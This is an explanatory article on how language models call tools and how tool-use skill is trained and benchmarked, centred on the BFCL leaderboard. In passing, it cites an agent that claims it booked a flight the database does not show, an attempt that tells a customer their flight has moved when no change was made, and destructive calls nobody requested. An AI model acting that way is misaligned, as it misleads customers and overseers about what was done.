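# Tool use by language models: how skill with the shell, the web and third-party APIs is measured

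## How a language model uses a tool

Tool use, also called tool calling or function calling, means connecting a language model to other software so that text the model writes can trigger an action, such as running a shell command, searching the web or changing a customer's record. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece (a token) at a time. By itself it can't open a file or look up today's exchange rate, and its knowledge is limited to its training data. Most systems now called AI agents are language models with tools and a loop that lets them use those tools repeatedly.

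Researchers measure skill with tools using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for deciding what counts as success. Some benchmarks test whether the model wrote a correct request, and others test whether it completed a whole job. The scores are hard to interpret because a model whose training data contained thousands of weather functions can write a plausible weather request without using the tool's description in its prompt. How much of the measured skill comes from this kind of familiarity is an open question, and answering it requires looking at what happens during a call.

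### One call, step by step

*How tool use works*, an Anthropic guide for developers building on its Claude models, states the basic rule that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a *tool call*, a structured request consisting of a tool's name and arguments. The software around the model, called the *harness* (or scaffold), carries out the request. It also supplies the prompts and tools and manages memory.

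Suppose an airline customer writes, "Move my flight, K7QX2M, to Friday the 18th," and the airline's assistant has one tool for the purpose. The tool here is invented, but the format follows Anthropic's *Define tools*. The developer first writes a *tool schema*, the machine-readable description of the tool:

```json
{
  "name": "change_booking",
  "description": "Requests a new departure date for an existing booking. Some fares carry a change fee. The booking moves only once the fee is paid.",
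  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Six-character booking reference"
      },
      "new_date": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "New departure date, YYYY-MM-DD"
      }
    },
    "required": ["booking_id", "new_date"]
  }
}
```

The schema enters the prompt as text. Anthropic's interface builds a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) from a sentence announcing the tools, formatting rules for calls, the schemas and anything the developer adds. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company does much the same for its GPT models, so the schemas use up part of the model's context (the limited amount of text it can take in at once) and cost money like any other input.

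The model now continues the text. If all goes well, the continuation contains this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "change_booking",
  "input": {"booking_id": "K7QX2M", "new_date": "2026-12-18"}
}
```

At this point the model stops writing. The harness parses the request, finds the function that belongs to the name, runs it with the two arguments and wraps the output in a result. As Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies, the result carries the id of the call, so that the two stay matched when the model makes several calls at once:

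```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
  "content": "Seat held on 2026-12-18. Change fee of 40 EUR due before booking moves."
}
```

The harness then sends the whole history (schema, customer's message, call and result) back to the model, which continues from there. A good continuation mentions the fee and asks whether the customer wants to pay it. Announcing that the flight is now on the 18th would be a mistake, because the booking hasn't been changed yet.

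Underneath the JSON, the model and the harness take turns writing a single text. Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4* shows this text in full for Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download. The schema appears between two markers that open and close a tool declaration. Another pair of markers encloses the model's call, which is the word "call", the function's name and the location in curly brackets. The harness is a few lines of Python that search the model's output for that pattern, look up a function of the same name and run it. The harness then adds the function's output after the call, and the model continues writing from there. Google warns developers against running whatever function the text names, and recommends a fixed list of permitted functions.

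### The same loop with a shell and with the web

The same sequence occurs with a different tool when a developer asks an assistant how many error lines a log file contains. Anthropic's *Bash tool* documents a tool for Bash, a program that runs typed commands. The tool's main argument is the command itself. The model might write `grep -c ERROR app.log`, which counts the lines containing "ERROR". The application runs it and returns the printed output, say 37, along with any error messages. The session persists between commands, so a change of directory in one call still holds in the next. If some lines have "error" in lower case, the command misses them, so a careful agent looks at a few lines of the file before relying on the count.

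To answer a question such as who is mayor of Tromsø now, the model needs a search tool and a fetch tool. It writes a search query, gets back a list of pages, and writes a second call to fetch the text of one of them. It then answers from that text, or searches again if the page is out of date. For Claude, Anthropic runs the search and fetch tools on its own servers, and several rounds can pass before the developer's application receives anything. The application itself runs bash and the booking tool. In all three cases, the model writes the calls and reads the results.

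A model that acts, sees the result and acts again is an *agent*, and this cycle is the *agent loop*. In Anthropic's version, the harness continues the loop as long as each response ends in a tool call and stops when the model writes something else, usually its answer. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including every message, call and result. Many services publish their tool schemas through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for exposing tools to models, so developers don't have to write every schema themselves.

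### What the model can't see

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, write the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. At step $t$ the world is in a hidden state $s_t$, which comprises the user's real intent, the code behind every tool and the health of every service. The model gets only an observation $o_t$: the conversation, the schemas and the outputs of earlier calls. It then produces an action $a_t$, a tool name with arguments, with probability

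$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The harness executes the action, the state moves to $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and a new observation comes out of the new state. In the booking example, the hidden state includes the fare rules, the number of free seats and whether the customer would pay 40 euros for the change.

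*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool as a name, documentation, parameters and an executable function. The model's output depends on the first three. The function runs elsewhere, and the model receives only its results. An example in Google's Gemma guide illustrates this, probably unintentionally. Its dummy weather function returns 15 degrees and sunshine for every location. The model therefore reports sunshine in Tokyo and, in a separate conversation, tells a user in Seoul that it sounds like great weather for a run, with nothing in either conversation history to show that the function is a dummy.

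Real tools have the same gap in a milder form. Hallinan and colleagues distinguish tools that lack proper documentation but could have it from tools whose behavior even their makers can't fully predict, especially search engines. The only way to find out what such a search engine does well is to call it and look at the results.

### ReAct and written reasoning

So far the model has written only calls and answers. The practice of interleaving them with written reasoning goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Chain-of-thought prompting already got models to reason step by step in writing, but without access to outside information, while systems such as OpenAI's WebGPT browsed the web without explicit reasoning. ReAct adds free text to the set of possible actions. This text, called a *thought*, is added to the history $h_t$, on which the next action depends, but it doesn't change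 the environment or return an observation.

The model was Google's PaLM-540B, and it learned the format from a handful of worked examples in the prompt. To answer questions, it used a deliberately weak Wikipedia interface that let it search for a page and get the first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. As a control, Yao and colleagues deleted the thoughts from the same worked examples. They compared the two versions on two sets of factual tasks (HotpotQA and Fever), a text game about household chores (ALFWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop).

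| Benchmark | Actions only | ReAct | Reasoning only, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact answers (%) | 25.7 | 27.4 | 29.4 |
| Fever, accuracy (%) | 58.9 | 60.9 | 56.3 |
| ALFWorld, success with the best of six prompts (%) | 45 | 71 | – |
| WebShop, success (%) | 30.1 | 40.0 | – |

Thoughts helped a lot in the game and the shop, but only slightly with the factual questions. On HotpotQA the model did better without tools. Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories by hand to see why. They found invented facts or reasoning in 56% of the failures without tools and in none of the failures with ReAct. Of the ReAct failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and in 23% the search returned nothing useful.

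*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's gains. It attributes performance in tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the problem at hand, rather than to the interleaving or content of the thoughts. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms hurt the results. This undermines the original explanation, but the finding concerns models that picked up the format from a few examples in a prompt, whereas today's models learn it in training. Gemma 4 has a thinking mode in which it works out which tool to call and with what arguments, and Google reports that this significantly improves accuracy. OpenAI requires developers to send a reasoning model's earlier reasoning back with the tool results, which keeps the thoughts in the history much as ReAct did.

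### Where an attempt can fail

The first step is deciding whether to call a tool. A request to translate a paragraph, for example, doesn't need one. When a model correctly makes no call, researchers call it *abstention*. Developers can remove this decision for some models by forcing a call.

Next the model has to pick a tool, which gets harder as the list grows. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

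The model then fills in the arguments, which users rarely spell out in full. In an example from Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to running open models, someone asks for the temperature in Paris and the model enters "Paris, France" and "celsius", though the user specified neither the country nor the unit. In the booking example, the model needs today's date to turn "Friday the 18th" into a full date. OpenAI's "strict mode" makes arguments conform to the schema, but it doesn't prevent a wrong date in the right format.

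After the call, the model has to use the result. The trap in the booking example comes at this step, because the tool ran without an error but the flight still hasn't moved. The result can also be an error message. According to Anthropic, when a call lacks a required argument, Claude typically retries two or three times with corrections before it apologizes to the user.

Finally, the agent has to finish the task, which may take dozens of calls. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and it never recovers from a mistake, it completes about 60% of ten-step tasks. Noticing and repairing errors therefore matters a great deal in long tasks, and a test of single calls gives almost no information about that ability.

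A *grader* is the program, person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can check the call by comparing the tool name and arguments the model wrote with a reference. It can check the final answer by comparing the model's closing reply with a known correct one. It can also check the final state, which is what the files, database or website contain at the end, whatever steps led there. The last two checks can disagree. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the database holds no reservation. In the K7QX2M case the call was correct, so a grader that checks only the call would pass an agent that went on to mislead the customer.

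### Pattern completion

*Pattern completion* means producing a plausible call from familiar names and formats without using the tool's description or results. A single call made this way can look exactly like one that does use them. Testers can still check for pattern completion by changing the names, formats or results, because a model that relies on it should succeed on interfaces that resemble its training data and fail on the changed ones. A model that uses the description should still be able to use a booking tool renamed `fn_17`, as long as the description explains what the tool does.

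Success with familiar tools is consistent with both accounts. Anthropic advises developers to use its schemas for the shell and file editing instead of their own, because Claude's training included thousands of successful trajectories with those exact schemas and it calls them more reliably. This shows that familiarity helps, but practice also helps people who read the manual. A more informative test is to change the interface, keep the necessary information available, and measure how far performance falls.

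The second condition is easy to violate. One part of OpaqueToolsBench disguises function names and removes the documentation. A poor first attempt there is weak evidence of pattern completion, since even a careful reader would have no documentation to consult. OpenAI's rule of thumb for developers, the "intern test", works as a fairness standard here. The test is whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model got. If a person could and the model still fails, pattern completion becomes a serious explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that small changes of wording reduced the accuracy of their 21 models, most of them small, by less than 5%, while misleading tool names and descriptions reduced it by roughly 40%.

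## How models are trained to call tools

A model may follow a tool's description or complete a familiar pattern, depending partly on what its training rewarded. Since 2023, developers have used three training signals: whether a call's result makes the following text easier to predict, whether a call matches a recorded one, and the score a program gives an attempt. Recent systems usually combine the last two.

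### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to use a calculator, a calendar, Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. They prompted GPT-J with a few handwritten examples to insert candidate calls into ordinary web text, at points where it gave a high probability to starting a call. They then ran every candidate and checked whether the result helped the model predict the next words.

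Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the tokens of the text and $i$ the position of a call $c$ with result $r$. The loss on the following text, given some extra material $z$, is

$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i} \log p_M(x_j \mid z, x_{1:j-1}),$$

where $p_M$ is the model's probability and the weights $w$ sum to 1. Only the next five tokens have any weight, so a call has to help right away. The filter keeps a call if

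$$\min\big(L_i(\varnothing),\, L_i(c)\big) - L_i(c, r) \ge \tau_f.$$

Here $L_i(\varnothing)$ is the loss with no call, $L_i(c)$ is the loss with the call but not its result, and $\tau_f$ is a threshold. Because $L_i(c)$ is included, a call gets no credit if it helps only because the wording of its question hints at the answer.

In a sentence about the length of the Nile, a call to the question-answering system returned "6,853 km" and lowered the loss by 2.08, which means the weighted geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the next few tokens rose about eightfold. The filter can let useless calls through. For a headline about a "fast train to success", a Wikipedia search returned a 1971 pop single, yet the call lowered the loss by 0.92. A threshold of 1.0 would remove this call, but it would also remove a helpful translation that lowered the loss by 0.70.

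Schick and colleagues then inserted the surviving calls and results into the text and trained GPT-J on it to teach it where to start a call and what to put in it. On a set of arithmetic word problems (ASDiv), the trained model scored 40.4%, against 14.8% with calls blocked. The model couldn't feed one tool's output into another because each training call had been generated independently. The method was also inefficient, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents.

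The filter favors useful calls, but the rule for choosing tokens can still produce a model that always calls a tool. With ordinary decoding, which picks the most likely token, Toolformer used a tool on 8.5% of the questions in a set called WebQuestions. When Schick and colleagues let it start a call whenever the marker that opens a call was among the ten most likely tokens, it used a tool on every question, and accuracy rose from 19.3% to 26.3%. On another set, the model with ordinary decoding tended to skip the tool where it could do well alone. The looser rule removed that selectivity but raised the overall score.

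### Imitating recorded calls

In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the training data pairs requests with good calls, and training raises the probability of each recorded call given its request. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Gorilla*, collected 1,645 calls that load machine-learning models from three public hubs. GPT-4 wrote ten requests for each, with instructions not to mention the API's name, and the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on the pairs. They trained one version on requests alone and another with the right documentation page attached to each request. The accuracies on one of the hubs, TensorFlow Hub, show how different the two versions were:

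| Training data | Tested with no page (%) | With a page from keyword search (%) | With the correct page (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests only | 83.8 | 34.3 | 82.9 |
| Requests with documentation | 0 | 41.9 | 94.2 |

The version trained on requests alone had apparently memorized the calls, since giving it the correct documentation page didn't help. The version trained with documentation depended completely on the page. When keyword search supplied the page, 55% of its calls named a real but wrong API, as one would expect from a model that copies whatever page it gets. Copying can also be useful, because in examples where Patil and colleagues edited the page to name a newer model, the call changed to match. But they split their data by request, so the same APIs could appear in training and testing, and the accuracies are weak evidence of performance on unseen APIs.

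Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, tested unseen APIs directly. They gathered 16,464 web APIs from a marketplace and had ChatGPT write requests for them and search for solutions with real API calls, backing out of dead ends. They kept 126,486 successful solutions and trained a LLaMA-2 model on them. On requests that needed a single tool, the trained model passed 57% when it knew the tools from training, 61% when the tools were new, and 62% when the whole category was new. ChatGPT, its teacher, passed between 54.5% and 65% of the same tests. (ChatGPT was also the grader, and agreed with human judges on 87% of pass-or-fail decisions.)

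Imitation on a broad enough collection can carry over to new tools, at least when the model gets their documentation. Qin and colleagues also tested their model on Gorilla's TensorFlow Hub test without training it for that test, and it scored 88.6% when given the correct documentation page. According to *MATCH* (2026), imitation generalizes poorly to unseen tools and unfamiliar arguments, but these results suggest that this is not always true. However, the new marketplace tools came with documentation in the familiar layout, and a new weather API can have nearly the same name and parameters as an old one. Training on randomized names keeps the model from relying on familiar names, because only the description then identifies the tool.

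### Reinforcement learning and group-relative advantages

In reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, gave one point if the output had the required parts in the right order, plus a correctness score from −3 to 3. The correctness score compares the model's call with a reference call:

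$$R = R_{\text{format}} + \left(6\,\frac{S}{S_{\max}} - 3\right).$$

$S$ adds up the overlap in tool names, the overlap in parameter names and the number of correct values. $S_{\max}$ is the score of a perfect match.

To turn rewards into a training signal, they used *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model answers each request several times, four in this case, and each attempt's *advantage* is its distance from the group's average:

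$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt more likely, a negative one less likely, and a clipping rule limits the size of each step.

Take the booking request from the previous section. The reference call names one tool with two arguments, so $S_{\max} = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4$. Suppose the model makes these four attempts:

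| Attempt | $S$ | Correctness | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | +1.05 |
| Right tool, wrong date | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | +0.48 |
| Right values, but `date` instead of `new_date` | 2.33 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.10 |
| No call; tells the customer the flight has moved | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.63 |

The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 2.61. The call with the invented parameter name would fail on the airline's server, but training makes it slightly more likely because the attempt without a call lowers the average so much. Once the model stops making attempts without a call, the average rises and training starts to make calls with the invented name less likely.

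With an all-or-nothing reward, the correct call would get an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other three attempts −0.58. The invalid call would no longer get credit, but a call with a wrong date would be penalized as much as making no call. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the request.

With 4,000 training examples, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B reached 58.4% on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of calls, against 36.5% after imitation on the same examples. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B reached about 44% either way, so the benefit isn't universal. A quarter of the examples had randomized tool and parameter names, which discourages going by the name. (Zhou and colleagues later replaced ToolRL's examples with deliberately perturbed ones.)

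Qian and colleagues also showed that a reward can easily produce a model that calls a tool even when none fits. When they gave format and correctness equal maximum weight, their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept its accuracy on ordinary calls, but the rate at which it recognized that none of the offered tools fitted fell from 56% to 16%. Replacing the partial credit in the table above with a reward only for exact matches lowered that rate even more, to 12%. Larger models lost only a few points under either change.

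A direct remedy is to reward a tool call only where it helps. In *ToolVision* (2026), a method for image-processing tools, the model first attempts questions with and without tools. Training then gives extra reward for successful tool use only on questions where tools made a measurable difference. Other methods penalize excess calls, though this could also discourage useful checks.

ToolRL uses reinforcement learning, but its reward depends only on the tool call, not the outcome. In *ProgAgent* (2026), a program checks the final reply and the state of the environment after the whole attempt, then returns pass or fail. That reward can teach a model to use tool results, provided the program checks the right things.

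### Simulated tools and environments

Training with outcome rewards requires an environment where a half-trained model can fail thousands of times, so a real airline's booking system is unsuitable. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, an AI agent built 1,827 suitable environments automatically. Given a category such as trip planning, the agent collects data from the web, stores it in a database and writes functions that serve as tools. It then writes a task, a program that solves it and a program that checks the solution. The solving program may reach the data only through the tools, which guarantees that the task can be solved with them. The agent then makes the task harder step by step, adding tools when the existing ones aren't enough.

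One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Such a plan takes a long search to find but is easy to check. A model can't guess the prices in the database, so the reward here depends on reading what the tools return. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, since a task it never solves gives no learning signal.

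The synthetic tasks weren't trivial, since DeepSeek's previous model scored 12% on 50 of them and the best closed model scored 62%. To test whether the skill transfers, DeepSeek trained a model with reinforcement learning on these tasks alone, and its scores on outside tool benchmarks rose. Only 4,417 of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks in the full training were synthetic tasks of this kind. The rest used real search engines, code repositories and notebooks, with requests taken from the internet or generated by models.

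Another approach is to have a language model simulate the tools. This avoids building a real environment, but *ToolVerse* (2026) lists hallucination, inconsistency and poor memory of earlier changes among the weaknesses of such simulations. A simulated airline system might confirm a seat and later return no record of it, and an agent trained there would have less reason to rely on tool results.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For the largest model, the developers used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, one of them for tool use. The specialists were trained in environments such as a sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user, and the developers then merged their weights into one model. The merged model still had trouble with unfamiliar harness formats, so the team returned to imitation to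 fix this.

Simulated practice can also be long. The training trajectories in *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) average 19 tool calls and run up to 209, some of them across 22 environments. Simulated practice doesn't require a dedicated reinforcement-learning stage either. The model in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) trained on simulated tools and users without one, and scored 60 points on τ²-bench, a customer-service test.

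Outsiders can rarely check how closely these environments resemble the benchmarks. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the developers of Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and other leading models did not release their synthetic data or detailed recipes for making it. The K2 team did publish the pipelines that generate its data.

### Why a well-formed call can still be wrong

In many models, the markers around a call are special tokens (vocabulary items reserved for this purpose), as in the Gemma example. Toolformer used square brackets and an arrow instead. Training teaches a model to write the markers but doesn't guarantee that it always will.

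*Constrained decoding* can guarantee it. Before the model picks each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p'(v \mid h) = \frac{m(v)\,p(v \mid h)}{\sum_u m(u)\,p(u \mid h)},$$

where $h$ is the text so far and $m(v)$ is 1 for a permitted token $v$ and 0 for a forbidden one. To block Toolformer's calls for comparison, Schick and colleagues did the same thing to a single token, the one that opens a call.

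Such a mask enforces only the rules that the schema states in machine-readable form. The booking schema defines `new_date` as a string and gives the format YYYY-MM-DD only in the description, so the mask would accept "next Friday". A stricter schema could require a date but, like OpenAI's strict mode, couldn't ensure that it was the right one.

On TorchHub, another of the three hubs, the version of Gorilla trained with documentation and given the correct page never invented an API, but 33% of its calls were still wrong.

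## Checking a single function call

The Gorilla team could count wrong calls because it had a reference call for every request. The most controlled tests of tool use work the same way. The model gets one request and a list of functions, and a program compares the model's call with a known answer, so a broken website or a confused customer can't affect the score.

The standard test of this kind is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the same group. Team members recount in Salesforce's *BFCL Audio* that they had trained their own models because they found no open model that called functions reliably, and then needed a way to measure how well a model did this. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that no standard test existed because it is hard to decide when a call is valid and to collect varied, realistic functions.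 They solved the first problem by comparing the structure of a call with a reference.

### Matching a call against accepted values

One of BFCL's easiest tasks asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 units and a height of 5 units. The model gets one function, `calculate_triangle_area`, which requires two integers, `base` and `height`, and has an optional string, `unit`. The reference answer, which EvalScope's *BFCL-v3* reproduces, lists the accepted values for each parameter:

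```json
{"calculate_triangle_area": {"base": [10], "height": [5], "unit": ["units", ""]}}
```

The empty string means that the model may leave `unit` out.

The checker converts the model's call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), the structured form in which programming tools represent code, and compares its parts with the reference without running the function. In *feat*, a code change that copied the scorer into Meta's Llama Stack toolkit, Python's own parser reads the call, and the scorer extracts the function's name and named arguments. It works out simple arithmetic, so `base=5*2` counts as 10. But it ignores unnamed arguments, so it drops both numbers from `calculate_triangle_area(10, 5)` and fails the call, even though it is valid Python.

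The checker then compares the function's name with the reference, looks for every required parameter, rejects parameters that the function doesn't have, and tests each value for its type and its presence on the list. Here is how five calls fare:

| The model's call, after the function name | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `(base=10, height=5)` | Pass | Both values are on the lists, and `unit` is optional |
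| `(base="10", height=5)` | Fail | `base` is a string instead of an integer |
| `(base=10, height=5, unit="unit")` | Fail | "unit" means the same as "units" but isn't on the list |
| `(base=10, height=5, decimals=2)` | Fail | The function has no parameter called `decimals` |
| `(base=5, height=10)` | Fail | The two values are swapped |

The call with the invented parameter would crash most real functions, while the one with "unit" would probably work. Both score zero.

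BFCL's checker sometimes rejects correct calls. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) needed a reliable checker for a program that picks the cheapest adequate model for each request, so they reviewed calls that BFCL's checker had rejected. Some listed the right items in a different order where order didn't matter. Others left out a parameter whose default value was already correct, or wrote a string or a timestamp slightly differently. The checker also couldn't compare objects nested inside other objects, and it sometimes confused a list of alternative answers with a list that was itself the answer.

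Agarwal and colleagues then wrote a more lenient checker and applied both to the same calls by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat. On 2,351 single-turn BFCL tasks, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.7%. The new checker accepted 67 calls that the old one had rejected, and rejected 6 that it had accepted. So strict matching cost this model less than three points on BFCL itself. On Glaive, another set of function-calling tasks, the same change raised accuracy from 44.0% to 88.5%. The method apparently works well only with a reference that someone has prepared for it, with the acceptable variants written out. (The lenient checker isn't perfect either. It accepts some strings because a small language model rates them as similar enough, and two similar strings can name different things.)

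### Running the call instead

According to *APIGen* (2024), the first version of BFCL checked some calls by their syntax tree and others by running them. In an example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants to know the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The grader runs the model's call and requires its result to match the reference result exactly, about 0.0013.

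Running a call makes the list of accepted values unnecessary, since any arguments that produce the right result will pass. But wrong arguments can also produce the right result. The swapped triangle call, `(base=5, height=10)`, returns an area of 25, the same as the correct call. An execution check therefore misses that the model confused two parameters, which an AST check catches. The mistake is harmless here, but it would matter if the function drew the triangle.

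Execution also takes more work, because the function has to exist as working code. An AST check needs only the function's schema, which is why Patil and colleagues could extend the check to thousands of functions. Functions that call outside services require accounts with those services. According to NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations*, the executable categories need at least four API keys. A live service can also return different results from one day to the next. The current version of BFCL has 22 subtasks and no longer includes a category that runs isolated calls. It still runs calls in multi-turn conversations, using its own simulated services.

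### Choosing a function, or none

BFCL varies how many functions the model can choose from and how many calls it should make. In August 2024, Patil and colleagues released version 2, which added "live" tasks, with functions and requests contributed by companies and hobbyists. The counts below are for version 4 and come from EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*.

| Category | Functions offered | Correct response | Non-live tasks | Live tasks |
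|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One | One call | 550 | 258 |
| Multiple | Several | One call | 200 | 1,053 |
| Parallel | One | Several calls | 200 | 16 |
| Parallel multiple | Several | Several calls | 200 | 24 |
| Irrelevance | None that fits | No call | 240 | 884 |

The category names are easy to misread. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out that "multiple" refers to the number of functions available, not the number of calls. In the parallel categories, no call needs another call's output, so these tasks don't test whether a model can look something up and then use the result.

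BFCL's Irrelevance category tests whether a model refrains from calling a function that doesn't fit the request. One task again asks for the area of a triangle, but the only function available is `determine_body_mass_index`, which takes a weight and a height. Because the user mentions a height, a model that matches words might call the function anyway. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) found this kind of mistake. Its three fine-tuned models made between 6 and 17 errors on the 240 non-live tasks, and in these errors the name or parameters of the available function overlapped with the request. Asked about traffic laws in Texas, one model called `lawsuit_search`. These errors look like pattern completion. The triangle task with the right function gives almost no evidence of whether a model is completing patterns, because the names `calculate_triangle_area`,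 `base` and `height` are enough to write the call without reading any descriptions.

A model can get a perfect irrelevance score even if it can't call functions correctly. The scorer in Llama Stack counts an answer as "no call" if it contains no call or if the parser can't read it. *ToLeaP* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B scored 0% in every category that required a correct call and 100% on irrelevance. A relevance category tests whether the model makes any call when one of the functions fits, but it has only 16 tasks and doesn't count toward the overall score.

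Irrelevance scores are therefore meaningful only alongside the scores for making calls, and the two often move in opposite directions. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), fine-tuning a small model raised its multi-turn score from 21.9% to 26.6%, while its score on the non-live irrelevance tasks fell from 88.8% to 75.0%. Qian and colleagues saw a much larger drop in their smallest model when they changed its reward.

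### Conversations, web search and memory

Version 3 of BFCL, from September 2024, introduced conversations with several user turns. It simulates eight services, among them a file system, a stock-trading account and a travel agency, with 128 functions in total. It has 200 conversations, each in four variants. One is the base version and another has a much longer context. The other two add a turn in which something the model needs is missing, a function in one and a parameter in the other, and the correct response is to make no call. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes how BFCL's checker works, based on a reading of its code.

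Agarwal and colleagues quote a conversation in which the user wants Omega Industries on a watchlist. The model first has to look up the company's stock symbol, OMEG. Later the user orders 150 shares at the market price, so the model has to look up the price, 457.23, and put it into the order. A model that makes up a price instead leaves the wrong order in the account.

To catch such errors, the checker runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. A turn passes if both copies end in the same visible state and every result that the reference calls returned also appears among the model's results. The model can use a different sequence of calls and make any number of extra ones, such as reading the same inbox four times, as long as they don't change the final state.

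A model that asks for permission instead of making a call fails the turn whenever the reference contains a call. The user's messages are fixed in advance, so nobody answers the model's question. In the base conversations, 322 of the 734 turns require the model to delete, send, pay or do something similar, and the reference never includes a request for confirmation. In earlier work, Kovalenko and Redchych had trained a model to confirm such actions, and its multi-turn score fell by about 1.5 points. They also rescored 11 open models with a penalty for destructive calls that nobody had requested. The ranking barely changed, but the leading model lost 14.5 points.

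The BFCL team changed this rule for its audio version, in which a model may have to work from a faulty transcript of speech. A simulated user answers the model's questions about details such as the spelling of names, because penalizing those questions would encourage reckless calls.

The multi-turn verdicts are also less reliable than those on single calls. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 200 attempts by the model MiniMax-M2.7 at BFCL tasks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 40. In a sample of 50 base conversations, 25 failed, 20 of them because the final state didn't match the reference. Some of these failures were real, such as a missing action, but others came from punctuation, from details irrelevant to the request, or from BFCL ending the conversation before the model could correct itself. Vaghasiya,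 Bhat and colleagues had a reason to look hard for faults, because their paper also presents a competing benchmark, but *Forethought* (2026) describes the same kinds of error.

Version 4 followed in July 2025. It has 100 questions that require web search, each tested with and without text snippets in the search results. Another 155 questions are about information the model has to store and retrieve, each tested with three kinds of memory. Version 4 also measures format sensitivity, which is how much a model's accuracy depends on the format of the prompt and the calls.

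The formula for the overall score, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, is

$$\text{Overall} = 0.4\,A + 0.3\,M + 0.1\,L + 0.1\,N + 0.1\,H,$$

where $A$ is the score on the agentic tasks (web search and memory), $M$ on the multi-turn conversations, $L$ on live calls, $N$ on non-live calls and $H$ on "hallucination", which is the average of the two irrelevance categories. Format sensitivity has no weight. In a short sample run, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus scored 85% on live calls, 85% on non-live calls and 95% on hallucination, but 36% on the agentic tasks and 38% on conversations, for a total of 52%.

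EvalScope is an outside toolkit built on BFCL's code. BFCL's own package documentation, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, doesn't state the weights, but published results fit them. *TOUMAII* (2026) reports an overall score of 37.8% for IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, lower than equal weights could produce even if the model had failed every irrelevance task.

The benchmark began with checks of single calls. These checks, including those for irrelevance, make up 71% of the tasks but only 30% of the score. Under EvalScope's averaging, one web-search question affects the total as much as 48 simple Python calls.

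Overall scores are also easy to misread because the official software counts any skipped category as zero. Web search requires an account with a commercial search service, and testing without one can lower a model's overall score by up to 20 points. Granite lost points this way when it scored 1% on web search in a run without the search service.

### Scores in 2026

The scores here come from researchers' own runs, not from the official leaderboard, and they include no frontier models released since September 2026.

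The small model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* got 95.5% of simple Python calls right before any fine-tuning, so a larger model has little room to do better.

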